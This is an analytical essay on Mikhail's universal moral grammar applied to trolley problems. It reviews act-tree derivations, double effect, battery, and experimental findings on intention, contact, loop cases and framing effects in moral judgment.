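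The trolley stories specify exactly what will happen. For acts that only risk harm, Mikhail borrows a calculus from the American jurist Henry Terry. It weighs the size of the risk and the value of what the agent endangers against the value of her aim, the chance that the act will achieve it, and the need to take the risk.

### Building the tree for Bystander

The trolley stories never use the words "battery", "means" or "side effect", and they usually leave out the agent's intentions. Levine (2015), in *The good intention prior*, points out that Bystander is equally compatible with two plans. Denise may want to save the five and accept the death of the one as a side effect, or she may want to kill the one, with the rescue of the five as a side effect. Readers must supply the missing information before any deontic rule can apply, and Mikhail proposes the conversion rules to explain how they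 do it.

In the version in which Denise stands beside the line, the reader first picks out four descriptions of a single movement of her arm: she throws a switch, turns the train, prevents it from killing five people, and kills a man.

The reader then puts them in chronological order. Mikhail writes t(0) for the moment of the basic act, here throwing the switch, and uses the letters n, o and p for intervals of unspecified length. The train turns at t(+n), and from then on it no longer threatens the five. It can reach the man only after turning.

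The next step is to identify the causes, which are partly implicit in the verbs. To kill someone is to cause him to die, so "Denise kills the man" becomes "Denise causes the man to die". The reader knows that a runaway train kills by hitting people, and can therefore infer that Denise causes the train to hit the man, even though the story may not mention it. "Preventing the train from killing the five" contains one causal statement inside another, because it means that Denise causes it not to happen that the train causes five people to die.

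Two rewrite rules now label the effects. A person's death counts as a bad effect, and preventing a bad effect counts as a good one. The man's death is therefore bad and the rescue is good. As Demont observes, these labels don't yet imply that anyone ought to do anything, since an earthquake can also have bad effects.

Mikhail gets from effects to intentions by assuming that people presume good intentions unless they have evidence to the contrary. They therefore take the rescue of the five to be Denise's end. Everything on the causal path from her arm to the rescue is a means, and the other effects are side effects. Throwing the switch and turning the train are means. The collision and the man's death are side effects, because the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty.

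Finally, the reader looks for battery and homicide. The man on the side track has not agreed to be hit by a train, and presumably wouldn't if asked, so the collision is a battery. Because it kills him, the act is also a homicide.

The finished tree has throwing the switch at the bottom and turning the train above it, where it splits into two branches. One leads to the rescue, and the other leads through the collision, marked as battery, to the man's death, marked as homicide. Since the act includes a battery and a homicide, it is forbidden unless double effect justifies it. Denise meets all four conditions for double effect: she directly intends neither the battery nor the homicide, she intends the rescue and not the death, five lives outweigh one, and she has no better option in the story. The act is therefore permissible by the principle of natural liberty.

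### Where the Footbridge tree differs

The same steps produce a different tree for Frank. He throws a man off a bridge, causes the train to hit him, prevents it from killing five people, and kills the man. He has to take hold of the man before throwing him, which adds an event before t(0). The good-intention step again makes the rescue his end. But now the train stops because it hits the man, so the collision lies on the path to the rescue and counts as a means.

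Slides from Mikhail's talk *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), given at the University of Pennsylvania Law School, set out the two trees with the time of each event:

| Event | Bystander | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touches the man | does not happen | t(−m), battery |
| Basic act | throws the switch, t(0) | throws the man, t(0), battery |
| Train turns | t(+n) | does not happen |
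| Train hits the man | t(+n+o), battery | t(+n), battery |
| Train no longer threatens the five | t(+n) | t(+n+o) |
| Man dies | t(+n+o+p), homicide | t(+n+p), homicide |

Denise commits one battery, after the five are safe and as a side effect of saving them. Frank commits three, all before the five are safe and as a means of saving them. Because he directly intends these batteries, his act fails the first condition of double effect and remains forbidden however many people it saves.

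The homicide is a side effect in both trees. Frank needs the man's body to stop the train, but he doesn't need the man to die, and the plan would have worked even better if the man had survived. This is an old difficulty for double effect, since a killer can nearly always say that he wanted only some physical result and not the death. Mikhail avoids it by basing the verdict on battery, because Frank cannot claim that he didn't intend the contact.

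This creates a problem, because battery includes some fairly trivial acts. Suppose Frank could stop the train harmlessly by pulling a lever, but a stranger is blocking it and refuses to move, so Frank shoves him aside. The shove is an unwanted touch and a means to the rescue, so it fails the first condition, just as throwing the man off the bridge does. Yet surely most people would allow it. Although the stranger has refused, Mikhail could reply that he consents hypothetically, since any reasonable person would accept a shove to save five lives. But consent would then depend on what the stranger ought to accept, and the reader would need to make a moral judgment to decide whether a battery had occurred.

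Demont objects to the procedure on the grounds that we can expect a rational person who understands a case to reach a verdict on it, but no general method can determine in advance whether an arbitrary computation will finish (the halting problem). He concludes that people know more about their own intuitions than a computational theory can capture. The objection doesn't work, because the halting problem rules out only a method that works for every possible program. We can still know that particular programs finish. Column addition always does, and so does Mikhail's procedure as described here, since a story contains finitely many acts and each step goes through them once.

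### Testing the tree with "by" and "in order to"

Some English expressions follow the branches of an act tree. "By" leads down a branch, from a result to what the agent did to produce it. Denise saved the five by turning the train, and she turned the train by throwing the switch. On the side branch, she killed the man by turning the train. But "by" doesn't lead from one branch to the other, so we wouldn't say that Denise saved the five by killing the man.

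"In order to" links an act to one higher up, but only if the agent intends the higher one. Denise threw the switch in order to turn the train, and turned the train in order to save the five. She did not turn the train in order to hit the man, which was a side effect. In Footbridge, however, Frank threw the man off the bridge in order to make the train hit him. "By", in contrast, marks causal structure whether or not the agent intended the result.

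In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) turned such sentences into an experimental method. A theorist draws the tree she thinks people have in mind, works out which sentences they should accept if she is right, and then asks people whether they accept them. The first of the paper's six studies tested trees for two classic moral dilemmas and largely supported them. Some answers didn't match the predictions, though, and the next three studies looked for explanations. In the fifth, Levine and colleagues applied the method to a less familiar case to show how it can settle disagreements about how people represent an action. They used the sixth to argue that their method captures these representations better than an alternative does.

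The unexpected answers are encouraging in one way, because they show that people's answers can contradict a tree. Without that test, anyone could draw a tree to fit a verdict they already know. But the method doesn't establish when people build the tree. Someone might reach a verdict through sudden alarm at the thought of pushing a man off a bridge, and work out the means and ends only when an experimenter asks about them.

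The position of the homicide in the tree for Footbridge looks like a weak point. If the man's death is only a side effect, then "Frank saved the five by killing the man" should sound as wrong as the same sentence about Denise, but it probably sounds fine to many people. Mikhail could say that speakers use "killing" loosely here, to mean the whole act of throwing a man in front of a train. That may be right, but theorists can learn less about the tree from such sentences the more often they explain answers away as loose speech.

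### Whether people presume good intentions

The good-intention step has had the most direct test. It is needed because nearly every action has many effects, and an observer has to work out which ones the agent intended. A student who raises her hand signals that she wants to answer a question, but she may also catch the eye of the student behind her, hit someone who has just stood up, and create a small breeze. *Presumed Innocent?* (Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, 2018) gives this example and reviews what psychologists know about such inferences. There is good evidence that even infants expect agents to take the most efficient route to their goals. If a character has been jumping over a wall to reach an object, infants look longer when it keeps jumping after the wall is gone. But efficiency can't reveal the agent's goal in Bystander, because throwing the switch is as efficient a way to kill the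 one as to save the five.

Levine and colleagues gave adults recruited online a trolley story in one of three versions. The first left out the agent's intention, the second stated that he wanted to save the five men, and the third stated that he wanted to kill the one man. Participants then said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible and chose whether he had done it to save the five or to kill the one. If people presume good intentions, the first version should produce the same answers as the second.

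Such a result has another possible explanation. A person who wanted as many deaths as possible could have let the train run on, so throwing the switch is itself evidence of the agent's good will. To rule this out, the second experiment reversed the numbers. The agent turned the train away from one man and onto five, and the choice was between saving the one and killing the five.

A third experiment tested 133 preschoolers, aged three to six, with a gentler story. Sally puts up a gate that keeps a squirrel away from five children's cookies but sends it to eat another child's cookie. Experimenters asked whether Sally had made that child sad on purpose, and whether she should have used the gate.

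| Answer | No stated intention | Stated good intention | Stated bad intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, five saved and one killed: he meant to save | 98.3% | 98.1% | 32.7% |
| Throwing the switch is permissible | 71.7% | 77.8% | 49.1% |
| Adults, one saved and five killed: he meant to save | 94.7% | 98.0% | 17.5% |
| Throwing the switch is permissible | 29.8% | 35.3% | 17.5% |
| Children: she did not make the one kid sad on purpose | 66% | 60% | 14% |
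| She should have done it | 60% | 72% | 22% |

Adults answered the questions about intention almost unanimously. When the story left out the agent's aim, 59 of 60 people assumed the good one, and 54 of 57 still did so when he had sent the train into five men to save one. Levine and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the first experiment, the answers were nearly 15 times more likely if the first two groups thought alike than if one group's answers gave no information about the other's.

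The format exaggerates the agreement somewhat, because participants had to choose one of two aims and could not answer that the agent had both or that they couldn't tell. Someone only slightly more inclined to suspect a rescue than a murder would have given the same answer as someone who was certain.

The children's results are noisier. Even when the story stated that Sally wanted to save the five children's cookies, 40% of them said that she had made the one kid sad on purpose. Perhaps they took "on purpose" to include anything she could foresee. Their answers still changed sharply when she had a bad goal, so they were following the story. But there is only moderate evidence from the intention question that they treat an unstated goal like a good one. The evidence from the question of what Sally should have done is very slight, with a Bayes factor below 2.

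The verdicts on permissibility are harder for Mikhail's model to explain. When the agent wants the one man dead, he fails the second condition of double effect, yet 27 of 55 people still called his act permissible. Some of them may not have believed the story, since eighteen of the 55 said he meant to save the five even though the story stated otherwise. But even if all eighteen permitted the act, nine of the other 37 accepted that he meant to kill and permitted it anyway. These people may have been judging the act separately from the man. Thomson and other philosophers hold that an agent's intentions bear on what we should think of him, not on whether his act is permissible. Approval fell by more than twenty percentage points when he had a bad aim, so intentions do affect people's verdicts, though less strictly than they would if the second condition were necessary for permissibility.

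In the second experiment, most people rejected the act even though they thought the agent had a good aim. This fits the third condition, since killing five to save one does more harm than good.

A finding by the philosopher Joshua Knobe seems to conflict with the presumption of good intentions. The chairman of a company starts a profitable programme after saying that he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. If the environment suffers, people say that he harmed it intentionally, but if it benefits, they don't say that he helped it intentionally. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* attributes the first judgment to emotion and the second to people's sense of what is statistically normal. Levine and colleagues reply that the chairman's indifference is information about his attitude, whereas their own stories give no such information. They add that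 the effect is much weaker when researchers ask whether harm was the chairman's intention than when they ask whether he harmed the environment intentionally. This reply seems fair, because only the first question is about his goal.

*Means to an end*, a 2025 study with 291 participants, started from a different hypothesis, that people tend to assume consequences are intentional, whether good or bad. This could be true alongside a presumption of good intentions. People might look for a purpose behind whatever happens, and settle on the good effect as that purpose only when there is one.

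Demont objects that this step turns wrongdoers into people with defective instincts, who would need treatment more than punishment. He is referring to a passage where Mikhail links the presumption to an old idea that humans have innate moral knowledge, including the precept to pursue good and avoid evil. But the conversion rule describes how an observer interprets someone else's act. An observer can presume that a stranger means well, discover that he doesn't, and blame him fully.

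Mikhail's rivals need the presumption of good intentions as much as he does. According to Levine and colleagues, the psychologist Joshua Greene draws action plans for trolley cases in which saving lives is always the agent's goal, without explaining how people know this. Evidence for the good-intention step therefore supports only one component of the model, and other theories can adopt that component without accepting the rest.

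It also leaves the nativist claim open. Levine and colleagues suggest that the presumption may be innate, or that children may learn it from simple cases in which people help or hinder one another. They compare it with how infants understand someone pulling a cloth with a toy on it. At ten months, infants are unsure whether the person wants the cloth or the toy, unless they have already seen her reach for the toy. At twelve months they assume she wants the toy, and they may well have learned by then what people usually want. The preschoolers in the third experiment mostly lived in one New Jersey county, in generally stable and nonviolent homes. Children who see more deliberate harm might presume less.

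### How much the story supplies

In everyday life, people have to work out for themselves which acts are relevant. A trolley story includes only the facts on which the verdict might depend, and omits details such as the weather and the colour of the train. It also stipulates things that a real bystander could never be sure of, such as that the five cannot get off the track and that the side track leads to only one person. Whoever wrote the story has therefore already interpreted much of the scene before the conversion rules apply.

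The objection has some force. *Moral dynamics* (2021) points out that research in moral psychology has traditionally relied on written cases that state what the protagonist does and thinks, and it tries to ground moral judgment in people's intuitive understanding of physics and of other minds. Levine and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. They set aside why some effects of an action stand out as possible goals while others, like the breeze from a raised hand, do not. They also concede that the causes in their stories are clear only given certain background assumptions.

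Mikhail's readers still have to infer the collision, the agent's aim, which effects are means and which are side effects, and the absence of consent. He can leave the first stage to a theory of perception or reading, but the speed and ease of people's verdicts on written cases are not evidence that the whole process from a real event to a verdict is equally quick.

### Whether Mikhail fitted the rules to the cases

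Much simpler rules also separate Bystander from Footbridge, such as a ban on laying hands on the victim or Greene's distinction between personal and impersonal harm. Mikhail's four conditions, two prohibitions and several conversion rules are more than is needed to explain these two verdicts.

Mikhail didn't invent the concepts of battery and double effect to explain trolley problems, since both are much older. His slides list other areas of law where he finds the same analysis of ends, means and side effects, including the laws of war, physician-assisted suicide, negligence and even hearsay. Under the laws of war, for example, an army may sometimes bomb a weapons factory knowing that civilians nearby will die, but may not bomb the civilians to frighten the government into surrender. Such wide use makes it unlikely that the distinction is an accident of two odd stories. But lawyers apply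 it deliberately, after years of training, so their use of it is weak evidence that everyone else applies it unconsciously.

Old rules can also be fitted to new cases, because someone has to choose which rules to use and how to define them. The law has a broader defence of necessity, which excuses some harms because they prevented worse ones. Mikhail uses double effect instead because the broader defence would seem to let Frank push the man in Footbridge. The choice is legitimate, but he relied on the Footbridge verdict to make it, so that verdict cannot also count as a successful prediction of the theory. Better evidence has to come from cases he did not use to choose the theory. The 2011 book adds twelve new trolley problems to the familiar ones.

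Demont suspects a deeper circularity. Mikhail follows Rawls in using only considered judgments, but the psychologists who build the theory also decide which judgments count as considered, and their view of people's moral competence changes as the theory develops. If they discard judgments that don't fit the theory, its predictions become trivially true. This is a good reason to fix the exclusion criteria in advance, but the objection doesn't apply to every test of the model. In the experiments on intentions, Levine and colleagues excluded adults only for failing an attention check and kept all those whose answers disagreed with the model.

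### What in the model is specific to morality

Most of the conversion rules would be just as useful for understanding a recipe or a game of chess. A chess player may give up a knight in order to save her queen, or save her queen with a move that happens to leave a pawn undefended. Losing the knight is a means, and exposing the pawn is a side effect. An observer who knows the game can build a tree for each move and label the effects as good or bad for her, though no one has done anything wrong.

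Experiments confirm that people represent ordinary actions in structured ways. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind Uses Syntax to Interpret Actions* describes work by the psychologist Matthew Botvinick and his colleagues on two kinds of action sequence. In one, each step leads to the next, as when someone buys a ticket, hands it to the attendant and rides the carousel. In the other, two actions contribute to the outcome independently, as when someone heats the oven and mixes the batter for a cake. People read a description of a sequence faster when the descriptions around it had the same structure, even though the actions were different. According to *The minimalist grammar of action*, two-year-olds can already follow and copy actions organised in a hierarchy of steps.

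These findings support the generative claim by making it more plausible that people build something like an act tree, which Mikhail only assumed in his derivations. They also fit Prinz's view that moral judgment uses such structures from a more general system. Coopmans, Kaushik and Martin (2023), in *Hierarchical structure in language and action*, note that the similarity between language and action has led researchers to suggest that the two share mental and neural resources. That would connect grammar to action in general, and moral judgment would be only one case of it.

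The good-intention step is more plausibly moral, since it depends on telling good effects from bad ones. But Levine and colleagues decline to define its scope. They allow that it may cover all kinds of evaluation, including practical and aesthetic ones, or only judgments about harm.

This leaves the deontic rules, and above all the concept of battery, as the part of the model most clearly about morality. Demont argues that Mikhail's theory faces a problem whether that concept is innate or learned. If Mikhail claims it is innate, he says, no finding could refute him, because he could always dismiss conflicting data as failing to reflect people's real competence. If people learn it, the theory can no longer do what Mikhail intends, which is to explain moral intuitions purely by the internal states of the person who has them.

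The first half of this argument is too strong. If children did not object to unwanted contact until someone taught them the rule, that would count heavily against an innate concept of battery. The second half confuses where a mental state comes from with where it is. English speakers learn the word "train" from other people, but their knowledge of it is still internal. Mikhail's procedure would work the same way with a learned concept of battery as with an innate one. If the concept is learned, though, the model offers little support for nativism, because people also use most of its remaining parts for recipes and chess.

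## Trolley experiments with adults

Mikhail's rules should also predict verdicts on cases other than Bystander and Footbridge. *Universal moral grammar* gave approval rates for those two and for four variations on them. In all six, a runaway train is about to kill five men, and someone can save them, but another man will die as a result. A person who only counted lives would approve of all six acts.

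| Agent | What he does | Batteries | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian | throws a man off a footbridge to stop the train | three, all means | 10% |
| Victor | throws a switch that drops a man off a footbridge to stop the train | two, both means | 37% |
| Ned | turns the train towards a man whose body will stop it | one, a means | 48% |
| Oscar | turns the train towards a heavy object, with a man in front of it | side effect, before the rescue | 62% |
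| Walter | throws a switch that brings a footbridge down in front of the train, with a man on it | side effect, before the rescue | 68% |
| Hank | turns the train onto a side track where a man is standing | side effect, after the five are safe | 90% |

Ian's case is Footbridge and Hank's is Bystander. Ned's is called a loop case because his side track leads back to the main line, so turning the train would achieve nothing if the man weren't there to stop it. Oscar's side track also loops back, but the object behind the man would stop the train even if he weren't there.

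Mikhail explained the percentages by the number of batteries in each act tree and their position. Ian commits three batteries: he grabs a man, throws him and causes the train to hit him. Victor commits two, the drop and the collision, because he never touches his victim. Ned commits only one, the collision. In the other three cases the unwanted contact is a side effect, and in Hank's it happens only after the five are out of danger. Approval rises when there are fewer batteries and when they are not part of the agent's plan. Mikhail called both the data and the hypothesis preliminary.

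The caution was justified, because he offered the explanation after he had the percentages. Six cases can be ranked in 720 ways, and only two fit his account, which doesn't rank Oscar against Walter. The match would be impressive if he had fixed the account in advance.

The number of batteries also distinguishes cases that his deontic rules treat alike. Under those rules, one battery used as a means is enough to forbid an act, so Ian, Victor and Ned should all be equally in the wrong. Yet almost half of the participants approved of what Ned did. They may overlook one battery more easily than three. In that case, the percentages measure how reliably people build the tree, and the rules could still be all-or-nothing.

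### Verdicts without reasons

Mikhail also co-authored a much larger study of four of these cases. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, collected answers from about 5,000 visitors to a Harvard website, the Moral Sense Test, between September 2003 and January 2004. The visitors came from 120 countries, but most were American. Each read three dilemmas and a control story in which someone could save lives without harming anyone, and the researchers dropped the 2.7% who got the control wrong. They compared only each person's first verdict, to keep one story from influencing the verdict on another.

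Of the participants who read about Denise first, 89% said it was permissible for her to turn the train. Of those who read about Frank first, 11% said it was permissible for him to shove the man. The figures for Ned and Oscar were 56% and 72%.

Both differences are far too large to be chance in samples of about 2,600, but the difference between Denise and Frank is much larger than the one between Ned and Oscar. The study measured effect size with w, calculated by dividing the chi-squared statistic by the number of people and taking the square root. It was 0.78 for Denise and Frank and 0.17 for Ned and Oscar. Squaring w gives the share of variation in verdicts associated with the story people read, about 61% for the first pair and 3% for the second. Only the second pair was designed to isolate the difference between a means and a side effect.

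The researchers then asked people who had approved of Denise's act and rejected Frank's to explain the difference. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it gave any real difference between the two stories as the reason, whether or not that difference seemed morally important. Of 597 people, 267 left the answer blank or relied on facts that weren't in the story, such as that the five men would hear the train coming. Among the remaining 330, only 30% gave a sufficient explanation. People who had read some moral philosophy did better, but only 41% of them succeeded.

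Some of the other participants said it was a gut feeling. Others said that Denise should save as many lives as possible and that Frank shouldn't kill, without explaining why the ban on killing didn't apply to Denise too. The coders counted such answers as insufficient, which is correct if the question is whether the stated reasons imply the verdicts. But Prinz thinks that people judge these cases by simple injunctions about killing and saving, and that the more vivid injunction determines the verdict. If he is right, some of these people gave an accurate but incomplete report of how they reached their verdicts.

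Finding people to question about Ned and Oscar was harder, because only 5.8% of those who read both stories in one session gave them different verdicts. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had seen only one of the stories and had either rejected Ned's act or approved of Oscar's. The 207 who replied answered the other story an average of 20 weeks later, and 68 of them approved of Oscar's act and rejected Ned's. The two coders removed every explanation that either of them considered blank or reliant on invented facts. Of the 23 that remained, three were sufficient.

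This evidence is striking but limited. Some people will change their minds about a dilemma over 20 weeks for no particular reason, and they would have no principle to cite when asked why. The study had no comparison group that judged the same story twice, so we can't tell how many of the 68 changed their minds in this way.

### Action, intention and contact

A second study from the same website, *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006), tested three principles in a wider range of stories. It analysed answers from 332 people, who each read 32 scenarios and rated what the protagonist did on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). According to the action principle, harm caused by doing something is worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. According to the intention principle, harm is worse as a means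 than as a foreseen side effect. According to the contact principle, harm is worse when the agent physically touches the victim.

The scenarios formed 18 pairs, six for each principle, and the two members of a pair differed in one feature. One set of stories about a runaway boxcar shows the method:

- Frank pushes a man off a footbridge, and the man's body slows the boxcar.
- Evan does the same by pulling a lever that drops the man.
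- Jeff sees that the man is about to drop and doesn't pull the lever that would prevent it.
- Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar, and as a side effect this drops a man in front of it.

People rated Evan's act 1.07 points more permissible than Frank's, which is the effect of physical contact. They rated Jeff's omission 0.70 points more permissible than Evan's act, and Dennis's act 0.50 points more permissible than Evan's. The last difference, the smallest of the three, reflects the distinction between harm as a side effect and harm as a means, which is central to double effect.

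Of the study's 18 pairs, 17 showed a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction, and the exception was a contact pair. The table gives the range of effect sizes (d) for each principle. Here d is the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The table also gives the results of a final stage, in which people saw pairs of stories they had judged differently and explained the difference.

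| | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size d, smallest to largest of six pairs | 0.13 to 0.84 | 0.15 to 0.70 | 0.07 to 0.62 |
| Explanation could account for the verdicts | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Said they were unsure how to explain them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference between the cases | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claimed a slip or added facts to the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

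Most people could state the action principle, but fewer than a third could explain the verdicts that followed the intention principle. When cases differed in physical contact, people could often name the difference but didn't want to defend it. One participant admitted being fooled because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man.

Some of the claimed slips may not have been real. People should have reported accidental button presses equally often for all three principles, but they reported slips or added facts in 9% of all the pairs they judged for intention, 9% for contact and 5% for action. Cushman and colleagues infer that some people invented an error because they couldn't find a reason.

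These results are good evidence for operative principles that people can't put into words, which the linguistic analogy requires, but weaker evidence for a single moral grammar that works like syntax. Cushman and colleagues point out that only some of the principles are open to conscious reasoning. They conclude that several systems produce moral judgments, and contrast this with Mikhail's proposal of a single mechanism. They also warn that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it, since someone who states the action principle correctly may have worked it out only when asked.

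The small effects are also a problem for the analogy with grammar. In four of the six intention pairs, the difference was less than a third of a point on a seven-point scale, whereas English speakers find "Him loves her" much worse than "He loves her". In *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, a survey of this research, May (2014) adds that people who read many similar pairs may guess what the experimenters are looking for and answer accordingly.

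### The misconduct findings against Hauser

Hauser left Harvard in 2011, after the university had found him responsible for scientific misconduct. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity published its own findings, which concerned his experiments on monkeys and did not include any study of human moral judgment. It found that he had fabricated data in a 2002 paper on rule learning in cotton-top tamarins, since retracted, and had falsified results or misdescribed methods in other work on tamarins and rhesus monkeys. Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct.

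This doesn't clear the web studies, because the 2007 study lists a Guggenheim award as its funding and so may have fallen outside the office's remit. It is more reassuring that Young and Cushman, not Hauser, coded people's explanations in the 2007 study, and that many other laboratories have since found the same large difference between Bystander and Footbridge.

### How much depends on touching the victim

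People can judge damage caused as a means to be worse than damage caused as a side effect, even when nobody gets hurt. If spilled bleach is running towards five of someone's rare books, many people think you may divert it, though it will then ruin one other book, but they approve less of damming it with a book that somebody loves. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, use this example to introduce a meta-analysis of 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. They wanted to know how much the distinction affects moral judgments and whether its effect depends on personal contact, such as pushing or bumping the victim.

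They analysed the studies in three groups, because results from different designs aren't directly comparable. Two groups used rating scales, and their effect sizes are roughly in standard deviations:

| Design | Studies | All | With contact | Without contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people rated both cases | 31 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Different people rated each case | 40 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

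The other 30 studies asked for a yes or no. Without contact, the odds of approving of harm were 2.18 times as high when it was a side effect as when it was a means. If half of the participants approved of harm as a means, about 69% would approve of it as a side effect. With contact, the difference was again much larger.

Without contact, the effect persists but is less than half as large. The figures with contact also overstate the effect of contact itself, because many of those studies compared versions of Bystander and Footbridge, which differ in other ways, including whether the agent diverts an existing threat or creates a new one.

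In 2009, Greene and his colleagues used variants of Footbridge to isolate the physical element more directly. They tested the effect of personal force, which is force that the agent's own muscles produce and that acts directly on the victim. Pushing a man with a pole involves personal force without touch, and opening a trapdoor under him with a lever involves neither. May reports that people were less willing to accept the killing when it required personal force. The effect also depended on intention, because personal force mattered when the agent used the victim as a means.

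In his later work, Greene describes the mind as having an alarm that responds to typical acts of violence. On this view, the alarm responds to the combination of intention, action and force, so people don't check for each one separately. Brain studies are needed to determine whether the alarm is an emotion.

Greene's explanation fits the percentages for Ian and Victor as well as Mikhail's does. Approval rises from 10% to 37% when a switch replaces the push, which removes one battery and all of the personal force. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with a case in which Ian grips the man's sleeve with one hand and works a trapdoor lever with the other. He still commits three batteries, by touching the man, dropping him and making the train hit him, but he doesn't use personal force to kill him. Approval should stay close to 10% if Mikhail is right and be closer to Victor's 37%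 if Greene is right.

Feltz and May discuss three interpretations of their results. The first is that the small effect without contact is a performance error, which they reject because the effect appears even in studies where nobody is harmed or touched. The second, more favourable to double effect, is that people do care about means and side effects, and contact only helps them notice which is which. Feltz and May compare this to seeing that an object is red, where having your eyes open makes the judgment possible but isn't part of the reason for it. The third is that people care mainly about the combination of contact and use as a means, perhaps because it shows how deeply the agent was involved in the harm.

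The second interpretation fits universal moral grammar best, and it would also explain why approval of Ian, Victor and Ned differs so much. But it creates a problem for Mikhail's theory, in which people compute the tree quickly and unconsciously from the bare story. If they need to picture a shove before they notice that someone is using a man to stop a train, the conversion rules are less dependable than he supposes.

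### The loop cases

Ned and Oscar should provide the cleanest test of double effect, because neither of them touches anyone and both throw a switch. But the results disagree:

| Study | Approve, harm as a means (Ned) | Approve, harm as a side effect (Oscar) |
|---|---|---|
| Mikhail | 48% | 62% |
| Hauser and colleagues | 56% | 72% |
| Zimmerman (2013) | 89% | 89% |
| May (unpublished) | 77% | 77% |

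Greene's 2009 study also found no significant difference between two cases closely modelled on Mikhail's. In 2007, the psychologists Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich found that people tended to accept turning the vehicle in a loop case and rated it no differently from an ordinary side-effect case, though the victims in their scenarios were injured rather than killed.

Feltz and May think the studies that found no effect were probably too small. This is plausible for May's own result, whose margin of error includes an effect as large as the 2007 web study's, but less plausible for Greene's and Zimmerman's. Multiplying the logarithm of the odds ratio by about 0.55, a standard conversion, makes yes-or-no answers roughly comparable to ratings. The 2007 difference then comes to about 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.48. For the comparisons without contact,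 the meta-analysis gives intervals from −0.30 to 0.26 for Greene's study and from −0.28 to 0.28 for one of Zimmerman's. Neither overlaps with the web study's interval, so the studies probably differed in something besides sample size.

People may have judged Ned and Oscar differently because of the wording. Ned's story first mentions a heavy object on the side track and then reveals that "the heavy object is a man", whereas Oscar's victim is a man standing in front of a heavy object. Waldmann and Dieterich suggested that calling someone an object makes the agent seem to treat him less humanely. The texts in the appendix also differ in other small ways, although Hauser and colleagues describe the two stories as identical apart from the critical difference. Only Oscar's story mentions that the driver has fainted and that the train is moving very fast.

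A defender of double effect could reply that the phrase merely helps readers see that the man's body stops the train. Calling the man a heavy object in Oscar's story as well would test this. If approval of Oscar's act then fell to the level of Ned's, the insult would explain the original difference. If approval didn't change, the reply would be much more plausible.

The overall level of approval for Ned's act also varies, from 48% in one sample to 89% in another, although the act is supposed to be the same. Mikhail's account is about the order of the cases, so it could still be correct, but a theory of which acts people find permissible needs to explain this difference.

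### Order and framing

Verdicts also depend on the order in which people read the scenarios. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that order influenced professional philosophers about as much as other people. Their cases tested double effect, the difference between acts and omissions, and moral luck. Order even affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the same for trolley cases among philosophers who said they were familiar with the problem, who had held a stable opinion on it, or who specialised in the issues involved. Making people wait and think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect.

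The order in which people see cases can affect their judgments because they compare the cases. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged a harmful choice by itself, the moral rules they endorsed affected their approval. When they evaluated both options together, their judgments depended on the total harm but not on whether the agent caused the harm or only allowed it.

The way an outcome is described also affects moral judgments. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which the outcome stays the same but one version describes it as lives saved and another as lives lost. Both descriptions are true of the same act, so a moral grammar that operates on the structure of the act should assign them the same verdict.

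None of this makes the main patterns disappear. In the 2012 study, people still rated harm as a side effect about 0.62 standard deviations more acceptable than harm as a means when ratings were averaged across the different orders, though the cases also differed in contact. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, argues that if the strangeness of the stories caused the verdicts, they would be inconsistent, which they aren't.

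The usual defence is that order and framing effects belong to performance, and the 2007 web study offers some support for it. Among people who had read only one story, approval was 16 percentage points higher for Oscar than for Ned. If reading one story had no effect on the verdict about the other, at least 16% of those who read both should have judged them differently, but only 5.8% did. Presumably many of the others noticed how similar the stories were and tried to be consistent, which is a reasonable candidate for a performance factor.

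But linguists can check such claims by removing the suspected limit and seeing whether the difficulty disappears. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" sounds like nonsense, but they say it is grammatical and merely overloads memory. Given time and a pencil, a speaker can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried something similar with their delay, and the order effects remained.

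It is also unclear which verdict reflects competence. Researchers who use only the first answer assume that it is the one people give before comparing cases or revising their judgment. But Rawls wanted considered judgments, and someone who has compared two cases and decided to treat them alike has arguably considered them more.

### What could count against the theory

No experiment can refute universal moral grammar if its defenders attribute every conflicting result to performance errors. Some results should still count against the theory. A large study of first verdicts, using many stories without physical contact, might find no difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. The meta-analysis makes this unlikely, but such a finding would undermine most of Mikhail's use of double effect. It should also count against the theory if a feature outside the moral grammar, such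 as a description in terms of lives lost, affected first verdicts as much as the features inside it and continued to do so after reflection. A defender could then call that feature a performance factor only by saying in advance what would remove its influence.

The theory also needs to make definite predictions. Fitzpatrick complains that its supporters rarely explain when people represent a harm as intended. He describes a plausible rule that an agent intends only the expected results that explain why he acts. Under this rule, Frank doesn't intend any harm, so the doctrine of double effect would permit his action in Footbridge. Mikhail focuses on battery to avoid this result, but Fitzpatrick objects that Mikhail simply stipulates which effects in his scenarios are intended.

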